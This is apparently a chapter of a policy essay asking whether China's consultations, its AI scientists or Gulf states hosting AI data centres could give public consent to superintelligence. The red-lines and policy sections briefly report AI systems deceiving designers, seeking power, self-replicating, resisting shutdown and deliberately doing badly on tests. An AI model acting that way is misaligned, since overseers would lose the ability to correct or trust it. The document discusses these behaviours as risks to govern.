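Some defenders of China's system base their case less on consultation than on the quality of its leaders. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel A. Bell defended a system with democracy at the local level, experiments at the middle levels of government and meritocracy at the top. Ideally, the Communist Party selects officials for intelligence, social skill and virtue, and tests them in lower posts before promoting them. Bell argued that voters are often badly informed, and that they neglect people who have no vote, such as foreigners and future generations.

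That last argument is relevant to superintelligence, which would affect both foreigners and future generations. But a good selection system gives leaders a reason to listen to these groups only if it rewards listening. The evidence that China's system rewards even economic results is mixed. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in 2018 that economic performance mattered more for promotion at lower levels of government than at higher ones. Earlier, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that strong growth helped officials rise within the Central Committee, though connections to senior leaders did help. Decisions on superintelligence would be made at the top, where the evidence for promotion on merit is weakest.

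Even excellent leaders would not necessarily have the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring that right from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy" (Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). A doctor may know best which treatment a patient needs, but the patient still has the right to refuse it. Buchanan makes a related distinction between a source whose instructions people have good reason to follow and a government that may impose rules on them.

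The philosopher Joseph Raz left more room for expertise. He thought an authority is legitimate if people do better at following the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. Rost notes that people can judge this from the authority's record without understanding its reasoning. China's government has a strong record on reducing poverty and building railways, but no government has a record on superintelligence. People can learn from a failed railway policy and demand a better one, but they might not get another chance if their government fails to control a superintelligence. A record of good results is therefore a poor basis for permission to build one.

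Bell himself regarded legitimacy as the hardest problem for political meritocracy. He did not think that results and merit had settled it, and suggested that the government might eventually hold a referendum on the system.

### Toleration is not permission to endanger others

Even if China had a decent consultation hierarchy and every group in it supported superintelligence, Rawls's theory would not give China permission to build it. His argument that outsiders should tolerate the way a decent people governs itself does not extend to accepting a danger to their own lives.

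If a decent people consulted its members about a dam on a river that never leaves its territory, other countries would have no reason to interfere. But if a burst dam could drown people in the next country, they could object however well the first country had consulted its own members. Rawls's first criterion requires a decent people to respect the independence of other societies, and a superintelligence that escaped human control could end that independence everywhere.

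The same is true of a liberal democracy. An American referendum might show that Americans consented to the risk, but Kenyans and Indonesians would not have voted in it. Consultation in China could at most show that the Chinese people agree, as an election does for Americans.

### Comments on draft rules

China's Legislation Law normally requires the national legislature to publish draft laws for at least 30 days of public comment, and ministries generally have to do the same with their draft regulations. People can send their views online or by post.

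China's rules on generative AI are a good test. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft and asked for comments by 10 May. Chinese lawyers and academics openly criticised the draft as unworkable. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final version in July.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products that serve the public in mainland China | The same, with an explicit exemption for systems not offered to the public |
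| Accuracy | Content has to be true and accurate | Companies take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies take measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Companies retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Companies correct the problem promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
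| Users' identities | Users have to give their real identities | No such requirement |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No amounts, with penalties left mainly to existing laws |
| Politics | Content reflects core socialist values and does not incite subversion | The same |

Almost every change made the rules easier for developers to follow, though the political requirements stayed. The critics were right that no company could guarantee a chatbot's answers were always true, and the CAC apparently listened. Other agencies may have pushed for the same changes, since one of the new signatories was the National Development and Reform Commission, which wants AI to spread through the economy. The CAC did not publish the comments or explain which ones it had rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whose views mattered.

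The exemption for systems not offered to the public is especially important for superintelligence, because a laboratory could train an extremely dangerous model and use it internally without coming under these rules. The consultation dealt with what chatbots say to customers and did not cover whether anyone should build more powerful systems.

The CAC's later rules on labelling AI-generated content changed less after consultation. It published a draft in September 2024, again with about a month for comments. The final version, published in March 2025, kept the central scheme, in which platforms mark content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. The government and the public mostly wanted the same thing on this technical subject, so the small changes are not evidence that officials ignored people.

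An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law later that year was less open. The legislature published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 11 October. When legislators met again later that month, the draft included a new article supporting AI research and calling for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. They passed the amendment on 28 October without giving the public a chance to comment on the new article.

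Large numbers of public comments can help change a draft law in China, even on a fairly political subject. A 2023 draft would have let police punish people for clothing that hurt "the feelings of the Chinese nation". About 99,000 people sent comments, prominent legal scholars objected, and the next draft replaced the phrase with a narrower ban on clothing that glorifies wars of aggression. But in 2020 legislators kept a 30-day waiting period for divorce in the new civil code, although it was very unpopular online.

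### What the congresses do

The National People's Congress (NPC) has almost 3,000 deputies. Chinese citizens vote directly only for township and county congresses, and each level elects the one above, up to the NPC. The Party controls who can stand. In 2021, fourteen people in Beijing, including the wives of detained human rights lawyers, announced that they would run for local congresses without the Party's backing. They withdrew within weeks, saying the authorities had pressured them.

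China's National People's Congress (NPC) has never voted down a bill in a full session. It came closest to a serious revolt in April 1992, when the government asked it to approve the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze, a technology project that would force more than a million people to move. Of the 2,633 deputies present, 1,767 voted in favour, 177 voted against, 664 abstained and 25 did not vote. It was extraordinary for the NPC that about a third of deputies declined to support the project, but the vote passed and the government built the dam. The journalist Dai Qing had published a collection of experts' objections to the dam in 1989. The authorities banned it that year and imprisoned her for ten months after the Tiananmen protests.

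In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), the political scientist Rory Truex described how the deputies practise "representation within bounds". They pass on many of their constituents' concerns about issues like schools, pollution and health care, but keep quiet about political reform. Superintelligence would probably fall outside those bounds if Xi announced a national programme to build it.

Deputies also have their own interests. Truex found in an earlier study that a chief executive's seat in the NPC was worth about 1.5 percentage points in extra annual stock returns to the company, and 3 to 4 points in operating profit margin. Technology executives sit in the NPC and propose AI policies, as Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, did in 2025 when he called for rules on AI face-swapping. Companies that hope to profit from advanced AI are therefore represented in the NPC, while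 campaigners against the technology have no organisation that could win a seat.

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, another national body, looks more like Rawls's hierarchy. It has about 2,000 members drawn from 34 sectors, including women, trade unions, ethnic minorities, religions, and science and technology. It advises the government but cannot pass laws. Rawls wrote that "elected bodies" should represent a decent people's groups, and thought a group's members could often express dissent when choosing their representatives. Ordinary members of a sector don't have that opportunity, because the Party and its allied organisations decide who joins the Conference.

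### A town budget in Zeguo

One impressive Chinese consultation took place in Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province. In 2005 local leaders had a list of 30 building projects that would cost about 137 million yuan, but they could afford only about 40 million. They asked the political scientists James Fishkin and Baogang He to help them hold a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people study a subject, discuss it and then give their opinions.

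The organisers selected 275 residents, of whom 235 completed the process. They received balanced information about the projects, talked in small groups led by trained moderators, and questioned experts. They filled in the same questionnaire before and after. Support rose for sewage treatment and fell for several roads. The town's people's congress then approved the twelve projects that residents had ranked highest. The local Party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, said he had given up some power but gained more, because residents now accepted the choices.

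On a question like this, Zeguo did better than many democratic towns. Random selection prevented officials from choosing a friendly audience, participants heard arguments on each side, and their answers changed what the town built. But the leaders had chosen the 30 projects, and nobody needed to oppose a central government decision.

In a 2011 article, Baogang He and the political theorist Mark Warren called this sort of practice "authoritarian deliberation." Leaders let discussion influence particular decisions but keep control over who governs and which subjects are open. Baogang He and Warren thought the practice might make authoritarian rule more stable by solving problems and reducing complaints, or people might get used to having a say and demand more. In the fifteen years since, the first possibility has looked closer to the truth. China still has many local consultations, but the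 Party has tightened its control of national politics.

The official name for the system is "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase Xi introduced in 2019. The 2021 government white paper *China: Democracy That Works* calls for people to take part in consultation, decision-making, management and oversight as well as elections. Xi has criticised systems in which people wake up to vote and then go back to sleep, which is a reasonable criticism of some democracies. But the white paper describes the Party's leadership as the fundamental guarantee of the system, so no stage of the process allows people to choose different leaders.

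### Do officials reply?

Rawls put great weight on the government's reply, and researchers have measured how often Chinese officials give one. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests to 2,103 county governments. Each was written as if from a citizen in financial difficulty who wanted help getting welfare payments. The researchers randomly varied the message. Some messages only asked for help. Others added that the writer might organise collective action with people in the same situation, might complain to higher officials, or was a loyal, long-standing Party member.

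About a third of the counties replied to the basic request. Threats of collective action or of complaints to superiors raised the response rate considerably, while Party loyalty made no clear difference. Threats of collective action also made counties more likely to reply in public. Many officials seem to have answered because they were afraid of trouble, rather than because they owed people an answer, as officials do in Rawls's hierarchy. That fear is useful to a welfare claimant but less so to someone worried about superintelligence, who can't easily organise a protest or complain to anyone above Xi.

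Low response rates also occur in democracies. Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou tested the online mailboxes of Chinese mayors and found that officials fulfilled 43% of requests for service. Distelhorst and Hou considered this comparable to similar services in democracies. Democratic officials also answer partly out of self-interest, since they want votes. The difference is that an American who gets no reply can campaign against the official without the official's permission.

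Consultation may also make people more content without giving them more influence. In another experiment, Truex showed some Chinese internet users the NPC's online system for public comments. People with less education and fewer political connections became more satisfied with the government and thought it more responsive, although they had only learned that the system existed. Better-educated people were not impressed. If the government announced a consultation on superintelligence, some people's approval would probably rise before it answered any comments.

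### China against the criteria

The scores below apply Rawls's criteria to China's national government, especially its decisions on AI. Zeguo would score higher on several criteria.

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No aggressive aims | Partly met | China has fought no major war since 1979, but threatens to use force against Taiwan |
| Basic human rights | Unmet | The UN human rights office found in 2022 that the detention of Uyghurs may amount to crimes against humanity |
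| Officials sincerely defend the law as serving a common good | Partly met | They explain laws in public, but courts can't overrule the Party |
| Every group consulted | Partly met | Comment periods are open to anyone, but the state bans independent unions and many other groups |
| Representatives from within each group | Partly met | Workers, women and minorities sit in both national bodies, but the Party controls selection |
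| Freedom to dissent | Partly met | People can criticise many draft rules, but may go to prison for opposing the leadership |
| A reasoned reply to dissent | Unmet | The CAC gave no public answer to objections it rejected in 2023 |
| Consultation can influence the outcome | Partly met | The CAC softened its draft AI rules, but not their political requirements |
| Freedom to emigrate | Partly met | Most people can leave, but the state restricts the travel of many Uyghurs, Tibetans and activists |

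Some of these scores are debatable. China's legislature now summarises public comments on draft laws at press conferences, and a defender of the government could argue that this is at least the beginning of a reply. A critic could say that dissent is unmet, because Rawls wanted people to be able to protest again after a bad answer. Neither change to the scores would make China decent by Rawls's standard, since a decent people has to meet all the criteria.

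China's failure on human rights would be enough by itself to disqualify it. China isn't a benevolent absolutism either, because a benevolent absolutism respects human rights. Rawls wrote that a state which violates the rights of minorities is an outlaw state even if it threatens no other country. If the UN office is right about the Uyghurs, China is an outlaw state by that definition. This doesn't make its consultations worthless, but a foreign government could not cite Rawls as a reason to accept their results.

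### A consultation on superintelligence

China could still hold a consultation that met Rawls's standard on this one subject. It would have to begin before a laboratory started training the system. The government would have to publish what it proposed to build, who would control it, what might go wrong and what would happen if China did not build it. Comments on a chatbot regulation could not replace this consultation, however many people sent them.

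The groups would include office workers whose jobs AI might replace, scientists who study its risks, and religious and ethnic minorities who might expect more surveillance. Rawls suggested that most of an oppressed group's representatives could come from the people whose rights were violated. For the Uyghurs, that would mean hearing from former detainees, which is hard to imagine under the present government.

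Officials would then publish the main objections and answer them on their merits. If an engineer said that nobody knew how to switch the system off safely, officials would have to address that problem rather than reply that the Party puts the people first. The engineer could explain what was wrong with the answer and get a fuller one, without losing their job or being visited by the police. The leadership would also have to be willing to drop the project. Otherwise, the consultation could influence only the details.

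In Kazanistan the rulers have to weigh what each group says, but the groups have no veto, even together. The rulers could hear that most people opposed superintelligence, give a careful and sincere reply, and build it anyway. They would have acted decently, but they would not have strong public buy-in. To meet the buy-in condition, a consultation would therefore need some measure of support as well as a duty to reply.

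Zeguo suggests how to add one. A deliberative poll does not have to be much larger in a country of 1.4 billion people than in a town, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. About 1,000 people would give a margin of error of around 3 percentage points. The government could promise in advance not to go ahead unless, say, two-thirds of the participants were in favour after hearing from both sides. Foreign observers could check how the organisers chose the participants, who spoke to them, and whether officials answered the published objections.

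## Can scientists stand in for the public?

A government that did not want to hold such a consultation might point to its scientists instead. Several of China's best-known AI experts have publicly called for limits on advanced AI, and some signed the October 2025 statement that contains the buy-in condition. Beijing could read the condition loosely and say that these experts speak for people who can't safely speak for themselves.

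### What the Chinese experts signed

The most eminent of them is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only winner in China of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao as a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, along with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now also works at Tsinghua.

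Zeng Yi's signature is harder to confirm. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American non-profit that wants to stop superintelligence, lists two earlier appeals that he signed but does not list this one. The first, in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The second, which Zhang also signed, was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Zeng's interview with the People's Daily leaves little doubt that he wants AI companies to slow down.

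Yao, Zhang and Zeng took more detailed positions at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang founded in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each of the five meetings so far has produced a joint statement.

| Meeting | Main proposals | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Immediate shutdown of any AI system that crosses a red line, including all its copies | Yao, Zhang, Zeng |
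| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, and registration of the most powerful models with governments | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, and proof from developers that their systems will not cross red lines | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and an international body to coordinate standards | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
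| London, April 2026 | Defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI | Yao, Zhang |

Xue Lan is a policy scholar at Tsinghua and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, so two of the most influential signatories are not AI scientists.

### The red lines

A red line is a capability or behaviour that AI systems must never be allowed to have or show. The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed five:

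- An AI system must not be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

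The rule against deception matters most for enforcement, because a system that could fool its testers might break any of the other rules unnoticed. The statement put the burden of proof on developers and called for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The Shanghai statement was more urgent, warning that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS. The London statement, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), dealt with a more immediate danger. It predicted that within a year, criminals and terrorists with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. It asked governments and developers to set legally binding thresholds above which companies would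 have to test a model and delay its release. It mentioned loss of control only briefly, as a future risk.

All of this is milder than a ban on superintelligence. A laboratory could build a superintelligence without crossing the first red line if people approved and assisted each step. The statement does not specify whose approval is needed, so a single engineer's might be enough.

A signature also does not bind the signer's company. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, but in November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu could say that its staff had approved the process, but a model that really trained itself without their help would still cross the first red line.

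Neither the Beijing nor the London statement says the public should have to agree. The London statement mentions public opinion only to warn that an AI catastrophe would destroy trust in the technology, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power.

### How close are they to China's leaders?

Many of these experts belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of universities and state research centres that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. In July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed that the government had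 supported the association's creation, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

CnAISDA has little power of its own. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had dedicated staff or a dedicated budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Some of CnAISDA's member organisations test AI models, but the association itself does not.

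The experts probably benefit more from their personal connections. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng serves on a national committee for AI governance and runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. In July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo.

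They can also speak to foreign politicians. On 29 April 2026, Xue and Zeng joined a panel at the US Capitol by video link, at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented. Fox News described them as officials linked to China's science ministry, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for inviting them. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could talk to each other (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

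### Have they changed policy?

The clearest case is from 2021, when a committee that Xue chaired for the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI, which said that AI should always remain under human control. These were principles, however, and Chinese regulators focused mainly on political content for the next few years.

Since then the leadership's language has moved closer to the scientists'. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, although the official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy rather than loss of control. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, and its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing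 the leadership.

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was the expert who briefed the Politburo at that session. Three months later he warned in a speech that AI able to direct its own training might develop beyond human control. If he told the Politburo the same thing, its members heard about one of the main dangers from a scientist they had chosen to consult. But no transcript of the briefing is public, and Zheng had not previously spoken in public about such risks.

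The language became more specific in 2026. In July Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". In September the committee that writes China's AI standards warned that AI was increasingly improving itself, and listed deception and disobedience among the risks. It also discussed reports of models that resisted being shut down or deliberately did badly on tests (MIRI). Self-improvement and deception had been on the Beijing list of red lines two and a half years earlier.

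The scientists may deserve some credit for this, but officials could have learned the same things from American companies, which published much of the evidence. The scientists have also had the most success with proposals that suit the government anyway, such as testing and monitoring, which give officials more control over companies. A halt would slow China's growth and perhaps make it fall behind in the race, and neither Xi's speech nor the passages from the September document call for one.

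Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. Concordia AI found that the companies' descriptions of how they carried out these commitments were too general to reveal much.

### The case for counting scientists

In China, scientists can say things that would be risky for most people. At a government-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species much more powerful than humans, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". If an office worker tried to organise a march with that slogan, the police would probably intervene. It seems better to count Yao's view if the alternative is to hear from nobody.

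Yao and Zeng also understand the subject and have thought about it for years, while a poll of the general public would record the opinions of many people who have never seriously considered it. The two scientists would die in the same disaster as everyone else, which gives them a strong reason to judge the danger honestly.

Representatives do not always have to be elected. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representing people means acting in their interests while remaining responsive to them. In *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012), Laura Montanaro defended some people who speak for others without being elected, as campaign groups often do. But the people they speak for need some way to authorise them and hold them to account, for example by giving or withdrawing support.

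### Why their agreement is not public consent

Chinese citizens have hardly any way to choose a scientist as their spokesman or to replace him. Readers can praise Zeng's interview online, but they can't form an independent organisation to do either.

Zeng's own research suggests that he does not share the majority's view. In the survey by his Center for Long-Term AI, only 27% supported the kind of six-month pause he had signed a letter to demand. The survey is a few years old, and the majority may have been wrong about the pause.

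The public may also worry about things the scientists leave out, such as surveillance or job losses. The Beijing red lines cover neither. They would bar an AI system from unduly increasing its own power, but they wouldn't bar a government from using AI to increase its power over citizens.

The scientists also depend on the state whose decisions they would be approving. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents in China are generally Party officials and that universities keep their research in line with national goals. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement work for a research academy under the industry ministry. Others, including a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun, have commercial interests. These ties don't show that the scientists are insincere, but if Beijing decided to build superintelligence, it could stop consulting those who objected and find others who thought the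 project was safe. A scientist with access to the leadership may also use it to make a danger worse, as the Soviet biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov did when he promoted a secret germ-weapons programme.

Their signatures may also help Beijing's diplomacy. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in international discussions. The association's website was only in English in 2025, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. When Fu announced the association in a Hong Kong newspaper, she also defended open-source AI, where China has many of the leading developers, against Bengio's warnings about its dangers.

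This explanation is incomplete, since Yao was in Shanghai when he gave his warning about elimination, and Zeng gave his interview to the Party's main newspaper. The government evidently tolerates some statements like these at home as well. But a foreign government could not easily tell whether a Chinese signature was sincere, convenient for Beijing, or both.

Even perfectly independent scientists could not replace the public, because the Statement on Superintelligence lists scientific consensus and public buy-in as separate conditions. If scientists are still worried, the ban stays in place whatever the public thinks. Public buy-in matters only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe but the public still doesn't want it, perhaps because it would take people's jobs or give the government too much power. If scientists stood in for the public, every such refusal would be counted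 as approval.

The present signatories also do not represent a scientific consensus in China. Singer and colleagues describe the signatories' position as a minority one in Chinese AI policy, which still concentrates on development. Even the scientific condition would require agreement among many more researchers, including some the government had not chosen.

### Scientists in democracies were not elected either

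Nobody elected Hinton or Bengio, and Western signatories have interests of their own. Signatories of the Shanghai statement included Sam Bowman, who works for Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and Scale AI (IDAIS). American scientists who depend on a company salary or a government grant may also be careful about what they say.

Yao and Bengio have much the same standing as experts, but the public can't respond to them in the same ways. An American who thinks Bengio is exaggerating can say so on television, and one who agrees can start a campaign or vote for a candidate who promises a ban. Sanders went ahead with the panel despite criticism from a cabinet member, and Vermont voters can decide whether to keep him in office. In China, the leadership decides how far the discussion can go.

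Western scientists have also not offered their signatures in place of public consent. The statement Bengio signed requires support from both scientists and the public. If an American president announced that Hinton and Bengio now considered superintelligence safe and that Congress therefore didn't need to discuss it, few people would call that public buy-in. Approval from Yao and Zhang should not count for more.

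### What scientists can contribute to consent

Of the four requirements of consent, scientists can help most with learning, because they can explain what a technology might do. They can give speeches and interviews, and they can publish test results. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, released a report on whether 18 leading models showed signs of approaching or crossing red lines. The report gives readers evidence they could not get from a company's advertising, but a laboratory that depends on the state might hesitate to publish an alarming result about an important national project.

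Scientists can give members of the public a little protection when they speak out. A blogger who repeats Yao's warning can point out that a scientist praised by Xi said it first. But this protection depends on what Yao is willing to say, and it would not cover a call to protest.

Scientists' signatures show only what the signatories think, so they can't be used to count the public's views. Scientists can sometimes influence a decision, as Xue may have done in 2021, but they have no power to block one. Chinese leaders could listen to every scientist on the Beijing list and still approve the project.

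Chinese scientists would be more useful in a deliberative poll like the one in Zeguo. Yao or Zeng could explain to a random sample of citizens how a superintelligence might escape control, and researchers who disagreed could argue the opposite. The participants would then vote in secret, and the scientists would have no more say in the result than anyone else.

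## Whose consent counts when a Gulf monarchy hosts the computers?

The organisers of a deliberative poll in China would at least know which population to sample. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), they would first have to decide whether to include foreigners, who make up almost nine-tenths of residents. They might also wonder whether residents were the right people to ask, since the country's largest AI site is meant for American companies and a superintelligence trained there could endanger everyone.

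### The campuses in late 2026

The largest Gulf project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which Donald Trump and the UAE's president unveiled in May 2025. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, equal to a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The computers are for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

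The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. By early December 2026 a G42 subsidiary had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned campus's capacity and could run about 100,000 of Nvidia's recent AI chips, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

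Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. The state oil company has since bought 49% of it for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034. The 2030 target alone is about four times the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, which Hancock (2026) puts at 467 megawatts in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*.

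Humain also plans to host foreign developers. It agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the Canadian company Cohere's next models (Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*). An 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia includes 50 megawatts for an American customer, but The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name the customer, and neither Saudis nor Americans can object to a project without knowing whose it is.

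War has made hosting more dangerous. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The next month Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Sources told Reuters that officials now expect to spread the later phases around the country and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. But G42 says work is going as planned. Buildings inside a mountain would be safer from missiles but harder to monitor by satellite if a treaty restricted what companies could train there.

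### Washington decides who gets the chips

None of these projects can grow very large without American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). By the same rough estimate of 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use only about 70 megawatts.

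A rule that took effect in July 2026 was far more generous to the UAE. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can now receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027

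Anthropic is not on the list, though other companies can apply to join it. G42 and Core42 must become American companies or reapply to keep their approval after April 2027. Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's new status, and Humain may be seeking outside investors partly to get a similar arrangement.

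General restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply, but the rule does not limit the capability of the models that approved companies may train in the UAE. The department published the rule without asking for public comments because American law exempts export rules from the usual requirement to do so. The American public had less formal say in this decision than the Chinese public had in China's chatbot rules.

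### Gulf money in American AI companies

Gulf rulers also invest in the companies that may use their computers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, co-led funding rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI in early 2026, and took part in one of $20 billion for xAI. In July it closed a $49 billion fund for further AI investments (Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026)). When Anthropic went public in November, MGX's gain on its shares was about $20 billion, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

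Minority shareholders can't order a company to build superintelligence, but a company that needs more money will be reluctant to offend them. Dario Amodei acknowledged this in a 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, which WIRED obtained. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because he thought it was dangerous to hand AI's supply chain to authoritarian governments. But he decided to seek Gulf investment, writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

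### Arguments for and against the projects

The hosts present the campus as a service to countries that have few data centres of their own. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so people in South Asia and East Africa could get faster access to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE is a major defence partner and has promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The UAE's ambassador in Washington made much the same case for the first chip approvals (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). OpenAI made Stargate UAE the first project in a programme that it said would spread "democratic AI", even though the UAE is a monarchy.

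The better argument for selling the chips is that the UAE agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China. If Washington had refused, G42 might have bought what chips it could from Huawei, and the United States would have had no influence over how G42 used them.

Critics doubt that security motivated the decision. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Under the rule, US officials will "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, which had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). Core42's chief executive replied that some of the commentary was "inaccurate" and that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will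 strengthen AI security*). Human rights groups say the UAE already uses sophisticated surveillance against dissidents, and they worry that better AI could let it do more.

This dispute is mostly about whether Washington can trust Abu Dhabi. Even complete trust between the two governments would not mean that either had asked anyone's permission to build superintelligence.

### Four possible publics

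Foreigners are usually estimated to make up about 88% of the UAE's population. The figure is an estimate because the government has not published a full count of citizens since 2010, when just under 950,000 of the country's roughly 8.3 million people were citizens. In Saudi Arabia, foreigners made up 44% of the population in 2024. Very few foreigners in either country ever become citizens.

| Public | Approximate size | Reason to ask them | Difficulty |
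|---|---|---|---|
| UAE citizens | 1 million | The computers stand in their country | They are about one in 8,000 of the people at risk |
| All UAE residents | 11 million | They live near the sites and share the electricity | Most could lose their right to stay if they objected |
| American voters | Over 240 million | Their government can regulate the companies and the chips | They can't consent for anyone else |
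| Everyone affected | 8 billion | They would all bear the risk | No institution can count their views |

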